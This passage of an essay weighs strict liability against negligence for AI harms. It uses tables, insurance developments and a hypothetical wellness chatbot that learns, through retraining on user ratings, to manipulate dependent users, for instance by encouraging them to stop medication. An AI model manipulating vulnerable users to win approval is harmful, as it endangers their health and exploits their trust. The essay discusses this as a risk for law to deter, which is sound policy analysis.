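In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes that governments pay for these wider benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes. But a general grant wouldn't change the deployer's decision in the example. If the deployer received $3 million whatever the chatbot talked about, it could still save $1 million by having the chatbot avoid discussing medication. The government would have to pay specifically for answers about medication, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could run such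 a detailed scheme.

This is a strong objection to strict liability for everything a chatbot says about health. It is much weaker for learned manipulation, because encouraging dependent people to stop taking their tablets has no comparable benefit. Section 519 would let a court treat the two differently. If strict liability is justified by the danger that training on approval teaches a system to exploit people, negligence would still govern a mere mistake about a dose.

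Henderson (2026) makes the most general attack in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, a *Boston College Law Review* article opposing strict liability for all AI harms. Henderson argues that AI activities differ too much for one rule, since a treadmill with AI is far less dangerous than a demolition robot. Henderson also argues that existing law handles new technologies better than critics suppose, that specific legislation and insurance can cover much of what it misses, and that no theory of tort law explains why AI harms alone should have a separate system.

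Weil can accept the first argument, because he wants strict liability for frontier systems, not treadmills. Henson likewise limits strict liability to some uses and to harm to people, land and personal property. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey also favour different rules for different uses, according to the abstract LexBlog published. Tilley's theory about delegating to machines may answer Henderson's last point, because it covers dynamite as well as AI. Henderson is right about existing law as it applies to the wellness chatbot's effect on A, for whom negligence and product liability both work reasonably well. Those rules do little for B and C, but section 20 would also do little for them.

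### What exactly is the activity?

Much of this disagreement is about which activity a court should examine, and that choice also determines who pays. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil tells Filan that if one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third sells it, a court would have to decide which of them did something abnormally dangerous. Strict liability would apply to those companies, and negligence to the rest. In the United States, a judge rather than a jury decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous.

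If the activity is defined as all AI deployment, a strict liability claim fails because deployment is common and most of it is no more dangerous than a treadmill.

Frontier development is easier to present as uncommon, but the experiments that showed learned manipulation used a small model. A rule limited to frontier developers would miss a deployer that retrained such a model. D's car crash might also be the wrong kind of harm. If frontier development is abnormally dangerous because it could help someone build a bioweapon or shut down a power grid, the risk of a car crash is not what makes it abnormally dangerous. D would have to describe the danger more broadly, as creating capable systems that deceive people to reach their goals.

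The third possibility is to define the activity as retraining on gameable feedback from vulnerable people. This describes what the deployer did, and the kind of harm has been foreseeable since researchers published those experiments. The activity is also easier to identify than one defined by a dangerous ability, because a company's records would show whether it trained on ratings, whereas the ability to recognise that a user is lonely is useful for comforting people as well as exploiting them. The word "vulnerable" narrows the definition less than it seems, since almost any product with a million users will have some vulnerable ones.

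It also affects how large the risk looks. Suppose careful testing prevents 60% of the two injuries a year, leaving an average of 0.8. Spread over a million users, that is 0.8 injuries per million. If they all result from advice to the 20,000 dependent users, the rate is

0.8 / 20,000 = 40 per million

This is fifty times higher, but a judge may still not find it high enough to compare with blasting. Retraining on users' ratings may also become common. Cursor already retrains its coding assistant on live use several times a day, although programmers are not an especially vulnerable group.

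The table applies each definition to the four injured people.

| Activity | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI deployment | No, it is in common usage | No, lost only money | No, suffered no physical harm | No, it is in common usage |
| Frontier development | Probably not, because A sought a benefit | No, lost only money | No, suffered no physical harm | Probably not, because the harm is of a different kind |
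| Retraining on gameable feedback from vulnerable people | Probably not, because A sought a benefit | No, lost only money | No, suffered no physical harm | Only if careful retraining remains highly dangerous |

The benefit exclusion covers someone who hires a horse, even though the rider has no interest in how the stable trained it. That weighs against an argument A could make, that the exclusion shouldn't apply to the third definition because A wanted advice and had no interest in the weekly retraining.

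*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives a reason for treating users differently from outsiders like D. Users can put some pressure on companies to be careful by switching to a competitor or demanding compensation, but outsiders can't. Weil acknowledges that this pressure works badly when the harm is hard to detect. A dependent user who rewards the bad advice with a thumbs-up encourages more of it.

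D's claim is the most promising, but D would have to prove that the chatbot's advice caused the crash and that retraining the chatbot would have been highly dangerous even if done carefully. D would probably fail on the second point in the wellness chatbot case, because simple tests would have found the behaviour, and would then have to rely on negligence or product liability.

Weil has also helped design a narrower form of strict liability that does not require defining a dangerous activity. Under a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, an injured person would have to prove that the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human did it. They would also have to prove that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen the conduct. The original developer would then have to pay. Some torts require a state of mind, such as knowing that a statement is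 false. If a court would infer that state of mind from the same behaviour in a human, it would presume that the system had it too, but the developer could rebut this presumption.

Foreseeability supports liability in negligence, but under this bill, the easier it was for the deployer to foresee the effects of its retraining, the less likely the developer is to be liable. In the wellness chatbot case, the deployer could have foreseen those effects, so D would have no claim against the developer under the bill. The developer would be liable only if the chatbot had learned something that no reasonable deployer or user could have expected.

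## What each rule leads developers to do

Liability rules decide who pays after an injury, but they also affect what companies do beforehand. Companies have to find learned manipulation before they can remove it, so much depends on whether the rules lead them to look for it.

### Whether searching pays

Suppose a company can search its chatbot for harmful strategies at a cost of 1 (say, $1 million). There is a 20% chance that the chatbot has learned such a strategy. If it has, the search finds the strategy 60% of the time, and the company can then remove it for free by restoring an earlier version. A strategy that remains does harm worth 10.

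The expected harm is 0.2 × 10 = 2 without a search and 0.2 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.8 with one. The search prevents 1.2 of harm on average, which is more than it costs. Whether the company searches depends on what it would have to pay if it didn't.

| Rule | Company's expected cost without a search | With a search | Effect of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 2 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | Saves 0.2 |
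| Negligence that excuses whatever the company did not know | 0 | 1 | Loses 1 |
| Negligence with a duty to search | 2 | 1 | Saves 1 |

Under a duty to search, a company that searched properly owes nothing even if it missed the strategy, and the victims bear the remaining 0.8. Because searching eliminates the company's entire expected liability, this rule gives it a stronger reason to search than strict liability does.

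Ordinary negligence law resembles the last row, since courts ask what a reasonable company would have found out. The middle row is closer to the law on domestic animals, where strict liability depends on what the keeper knew. Under such a rule, a developer would do best by not checking whether its chatbot manipulates people. The EU's product rules are closer to strict liability, because their development risk defence excuses companies only for defects that nobody could have discovered.

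The table assumes that the company pays for all the harm it is liable for. With manipulation it often won't, because many victims never realise what happened to them, some even give the manipulative response a thumbs-up, and the law may not compensate losses like B's and C's. Suppose the company expects to pay for only 60% of the harm. Under strict liability, searching then saves it 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, which is less than the search's cost of 1, so it doesn't search. Under a duty to search, searching saves it 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so it still searches. Strict liability therefore has a real weakness in manipulation cases, because it prompts this search only if the company expects to pay for more than 83% of the harm (1/1.2), whereas a duty to search prompts it at anything above 50% (1/2).

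The duty to search also has weaknesses. Because a claimant must prove that the missing search made a difference, a company could escape liability for skipping a search that would catch only 40% of strategies, even if the search would cost only 0.5 and prevent 0.8 of harm. A strictly liable company would run that search. A court must also be able to distinguish a serious search from a token one. The wellness chatbot's deployer could run the standard tests every week, knowing they include no dependent users, and call that a search. Under strict liability, running those useless tests would not reduce the deployer's liability.

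### How carefully and how often

Weil's distinction between care and activity also appears in the work of the legal economist Steven Shavell, which Ramakrishnan discusses. Negligence law mostly controls how carefully people do something, while strict liability can also control how much of it they do.

Suppose the deployer searches after every retraining. Each retraining then costs it 1 and leaves 0.8 of expected harm, for a full cost of 1.8. Under negligence, a careful deployer pays only 1, so it will go ahead with a retraining worth 1.5 to it, even though the full cost is higher. Under strict liability, it would pay the full 1.8 and retrain less often.

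One explanation for this limit on negligence is that courts aren't competent to decide how much of an activity is right. They can decide that nobody should sell a product, as in the drug case that Ramakrishnan cites against Weil, but they would find it harder to judge whether a developer's fortieth retraining of the year was worthwhile. Shavell's distinction still favours strict liability when the question is how often to do something.

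It counts against strict liability if users get benefits that the company can't charge for, such as the chatbot's honest answers about medication. Shavell, like Weil, would keep strict liability and add a subsidy. He also argues in his 2018 article that limiting strict liability to uncommon activities is a mistake.

### Companies that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has less than $1 trillion in assets and can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no reason to give up the extra profit. Under negligence, choosing the more cautious release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, in which case the company would survive.

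In a second example of his, with smaller numbers, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion in harm and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns show the developer's total expected cost for each programme. Under strict liability, this is the price of the programme plus the probability of harm multiplied by $5 billion.

| Safety programme | Price | Remaining risk | Total under strict liability | Total under negligence, if the court considers it careful enough |
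|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced programme if courts would accept that programme but not the basic one, because $50 million is less than the $60 million it would expect to lose by being careless. Ramakrishnan is therefore right that negligence can work better than strict liability when a company can't pay.

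However, on his own figures, negligence gives the developer too weak an incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme as well, although he thinks the incentive is significant. The comprehensive programme is best for society because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million of expected harm, so a court applying the Hand formula would require it. But the developer would then go back to the basic programme, because being careless would cost it $60 million and being careful would cost it $200 million. Negligence therefore helps here only if courts set a lower standard than the Hand formula implies.

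Smaller harms raise the same problem for smaller companies. If the company in the search example has assets of 6, strict liability no longer makes the search worthwhile, for the same reason as when it expected to pay for only 60% of the harm. A duty to search still makes it worthwhile. So insolvency is likely to matter more for small deployers than for the largest developers, and Character Technologies' bankruptcy shows that it can happen.

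Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its managers that better testing may save the business after a disaster, an argument the lawyer can't make under strict liability. He also says that a company that knows it has caused more harm than it can pay for may take bigger risks before the judgment arrives, hoping to earn enough to survive. He expects that problem under any liability rule, though perhaps less under negligence.

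### When a search creates evidence

Searching for learned manipulation costs money and also produces records that an injured person's lawyers can demand. Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage companies from investigating their products, studying the results closely or publishing them. Test records can prove diligence, but they can also help prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger, which may lead to punitive damages. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer products have similar incentives, but regulators can require them to test and report. AI developers face no comparable regime, although society relies on them to discover most of the risks.

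Neither negligence nor strict liability is worse in every respect. Negligence makes evidence of what a company knew more damaging, because knowledge helps to prove fault, while strict liability makes evidence of causation more damaging, because it may be almost all the claimant needs. Suppose victims recover 60% of their losses without test records and all of their losses with them. A strictly liable company then expects to pay 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 if it doesn't search and 1.8 if it does, so it is better off not searching. Under a duty to search, it expects to pay 1.2 if it doesn't search and 1 if it does. The duty therefore still gives the company a reason to search, as long as the records show a proper search and not a warning that somebody ignored.

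Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy. If a criminal uses a copy for a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model it was, whereas a model on the developer's own servers leaves logs. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, a court might consider that release careless, which would offset the incentive, but strict liability has no such offset. The wellness chatbot's deployer similarly chooses whether to keep old versions of its model, which A's expert would need for a comparison.

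Negligence cases can also reveal information that companies would not publish, because claimants must investigate a company's precautions and internal discussions to prove fault. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the resulting damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it pays. He doubts that this justifies making every victim prove fault in detail, and points out that people suing AI companies look for evidence of fault anyway. The complaint over Adam Raine's death, for example, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week.

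Publishing a test result also makes the danger discoverable by everyone, so the developer may deprive its own customers of the development risk defence.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could cover damages that a company can't pay, but insurers have become wary of AI. Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls this "silent AI" and describes how it is ending. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The exclusions define generative AI as any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, which includes chatbots.

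Two of the three exclusions that Insurance Journal (2026) describes apply to bodily injury. One removes it from the general liability policy, and the other removes it from cover for a company's products and completed work. Either could leave the deployer uninsured against A's claim. D's claim might be more disputed, because the exclusions apply to injuries "arising out of" generative AI, and the deployer could argue that D's injuries arose out of A's driving. B's lost money would more naturally fall under errors and omissions insurance, which covers bad professional work. The insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for that kind of policy in 2025.

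In July 2026, nobody knew how many insurers would adopt the standard exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt some version quickly, though some might charge extra for the risk instead. A few have begun to offer explicit cover. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that CFC added it to its intellectual property policy. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that Cowbell announced a separate policy for American businesses that deploy AI agents. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* finds that some British insurers are moving towards explicit cover, while American insurers are concentrating on exclusions.

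The largest developers can't buy enough insurance. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, though one source told the Financial Times that the figure was much lower (Insurance Journal, 2025). All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims.

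Insurers have trouble pricing the risk of learned manipulation for two reasons. They have little loss history to work from, since most AI lawsuits so far have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination. Also, one fault can injure many people at once. Suppose an insurer covers 100 deployers, each with a 20% chance of a loss of 10 in a given year. It expects to pay 200 a year. If the losses are independent, the total will exceed 300 in fewer than one year in a hundred. But if all 100 deployers use the same model and the fault lies there, the insurer has an 80% chance of paying nothing each year and a 20% chance of paying 1,000, so it needs far more capital to cover the same average loss.

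Weekly retraining also makes the risk harder for an insurer to price, because a test at launch reveals little about the chatbot two months later. The insurer would have to keep testing throughout the year, which is feasible because a tester playing a dependent user can find the behaviour quickly.

How an insurer sets its premiums also determines whether its customers search. If it charges everyone 2, a strictly liable company has no financial reason to spend 1 on a search, because the insurer gets the benefit. If it charges 0.8 to companies that search properly and 2 to the rest, the incentive returns. *Insuring emerging risks* recommends premiums of this kind, tied to safety standards and certification, and suggests governments could make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. Compulsory insurance with a flat premium would pay victims but make companies less likely to search.

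Opinions differ on whether the insurance market will develop. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, consider the pessimism exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that insurance against cyberattacks also started small and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) cites the same history but expects AI to be harder to insure, because it is more complex and changes faster, which makes past losses of little use in predicting future ones. It suggests that rules on disclosing AI incidents could help insurers to price more of these risks. That seems right for learned manipulation, since victims who never notice it won't file the claims that insurers would learn from.

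*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that even if the insurance market works, strict liability would duplicate much of the insurance people already have. For example, A may have health insurance that covers the hospital bill and also pay for the deployer's liability insurance through the price of the app. Strict liability could then leave potential victims worse off unless the gain in safety justified the extra expense.

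### Rules that combine fault and strict liability

Lawmakers can also combine rules. The table applies several mixed designs to the search example, in which plain strict liability saves the company 0.2. The assumptions are that a company that has searched can rebut a presumption of fault three times out of four, and that the company can pay whatever it owes.

| Design | Company's expected cost without a search | With a search | Effect of searching |
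|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed fault, which the company can rebut | 2 | 1.2 | Saves 0.8 |
| Strict liability, with damages halved after an audited search | 2 | 1.4 | Saves 0.6 |
| Strict liability, with damages doubled if nobody independent searched | 4 | 1.8 | Saves 2.2 |
| Compensation fund with the same levy of 2 for everyone | 2 | 3 | Loses 1 |
| Compensation fund with a levy that reflects testing | 2 | 1.8 | Saves 0.2 |

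Presumed fault works much like a duty to search, but the company has to show what it did, so the victim doesn't have to find out which tests the company skipped. The stronger version of the malfunction inference and the EU's presumptions also shift part of the burden of proof, though the EU's presumptions cover defects and causation, not fault. According to Ramakrishnan, a reversed burden also leaves a company near insolvency some reason to be careful, because a careful company still has a chance of winning. Presumed fault fails if courts accept any collection of test results as a rebuttal.

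Halving the damages after an audited search gives developers more reason to search, but at the victims' expense, because someone injured by a strategy the auditor missed would recover only half. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures instead consider extra damages for developers that cause harm without having employed independent investigators. Victims would then still be entitled to full damages, and the incentive would be much stronger. But doubling the damages has no effect on a company that can't pay the original sum, which is one reason to consider his suggestion to make directors personally liable after certain catastrophes. Reduced and extra damages both depend on the auditor. An auditor who relies on the developer for access and future work may not want to find much, and one who only repeats the developer's tests would have passed the wellness chatbot.

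A legislature could also protect test results, for instance by barring claimants from using results that a company had published. This would remove a deterrent to searching but add no incentive. In the earlier example, where records raise the victims' recovery from 60% to 100%, protection would keep it at 60%, and searching would still save a strictly liable company only 0.72. Protection could also deprive A of the best evidence. A narrower rule would stop claimants from using published results to seek punitive damages but let them use the results to prove causation. Even this rule should not protect a company that found the danger and released the chatbot unchanged. Ramakrishnan again prefers a penalty, proposing extra damages for developers that fail to discover or disclose harm they have caused.

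Compensation funds help victims most when the company is bankrupt or nobody can prove fault. The American scheme for vaccine injuries shields manufacturers from liability and, according to research that Ramakrishnan cites, revived the vaccine market. Vaccine makers, however, must satisfy a regulator before they sell a vaccine. A chatbot fund financed by a flat levy would remove developers' financial reason to search for manipulation and put nothing in its place. Ramakrishnan also questions why a public fund should cover people injured by AI and not people with the same injuries from other causes.

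*Liability for robots I* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021) addresses failures that a manufacturer did not foresee, such as when a self-driving car lacks the information that teenagers use a certain street for drag racing. Ordinary product law wouldn't treat that gap as a design flaw. The paper proposes combining negligence rules with strict liability for manufacturers, to encourage research into such failures. One way to apply this to the wellness chatbot would be to make a careless deployer pay for A's injury, and the developer pay only if the deployer had been careful. The developer would then have a reason to study how its model behaves after retraining, but also to license it to careless deployers, because their carelessness would relieve it of liability.

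Ramakrishnan doubts that any adjustment to liability will be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate risks and let independent parties check that they do. The search example supports this view. A fine of slightly more than 1 for skipping the search would make the company search even if its victims never noticed the harm or it could not have paid them. The fine works only if the regulator can recognise a proper search. But courts also need to recognise one under most of the mixed rules, and a regulator can check before anyone is hurt.

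Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on how people use a system and what kind of harm it does. They acknowledge that tort law has moved in the opposite direction over centuries, from many particular rules towards more uniform standards of care.

Their approach suits a technology used both to drive cars and to comfort lonely people, but it gives companies a reason to describe their products strategically. If health advice carried strict liability and companionship only negligence, the deployer would advertise its product as a companion. Separating kinds of harm is also difficult because a company looks for all of them in a single search. Suppose that 6 of the 10 units of harm are physical injuries under strict liability, and the other 4 are financial losses that no rule covers. Searching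 then saves the company only 0.72, which is less than the search costs, so it doesn't search. People at risk of physical injury are therefore less safe because people who lose money have no claim. If the financial losses instead fell under negligence with a duty to search, the company would expect to pay 2 without a search and 1.48 with one, so it would search.
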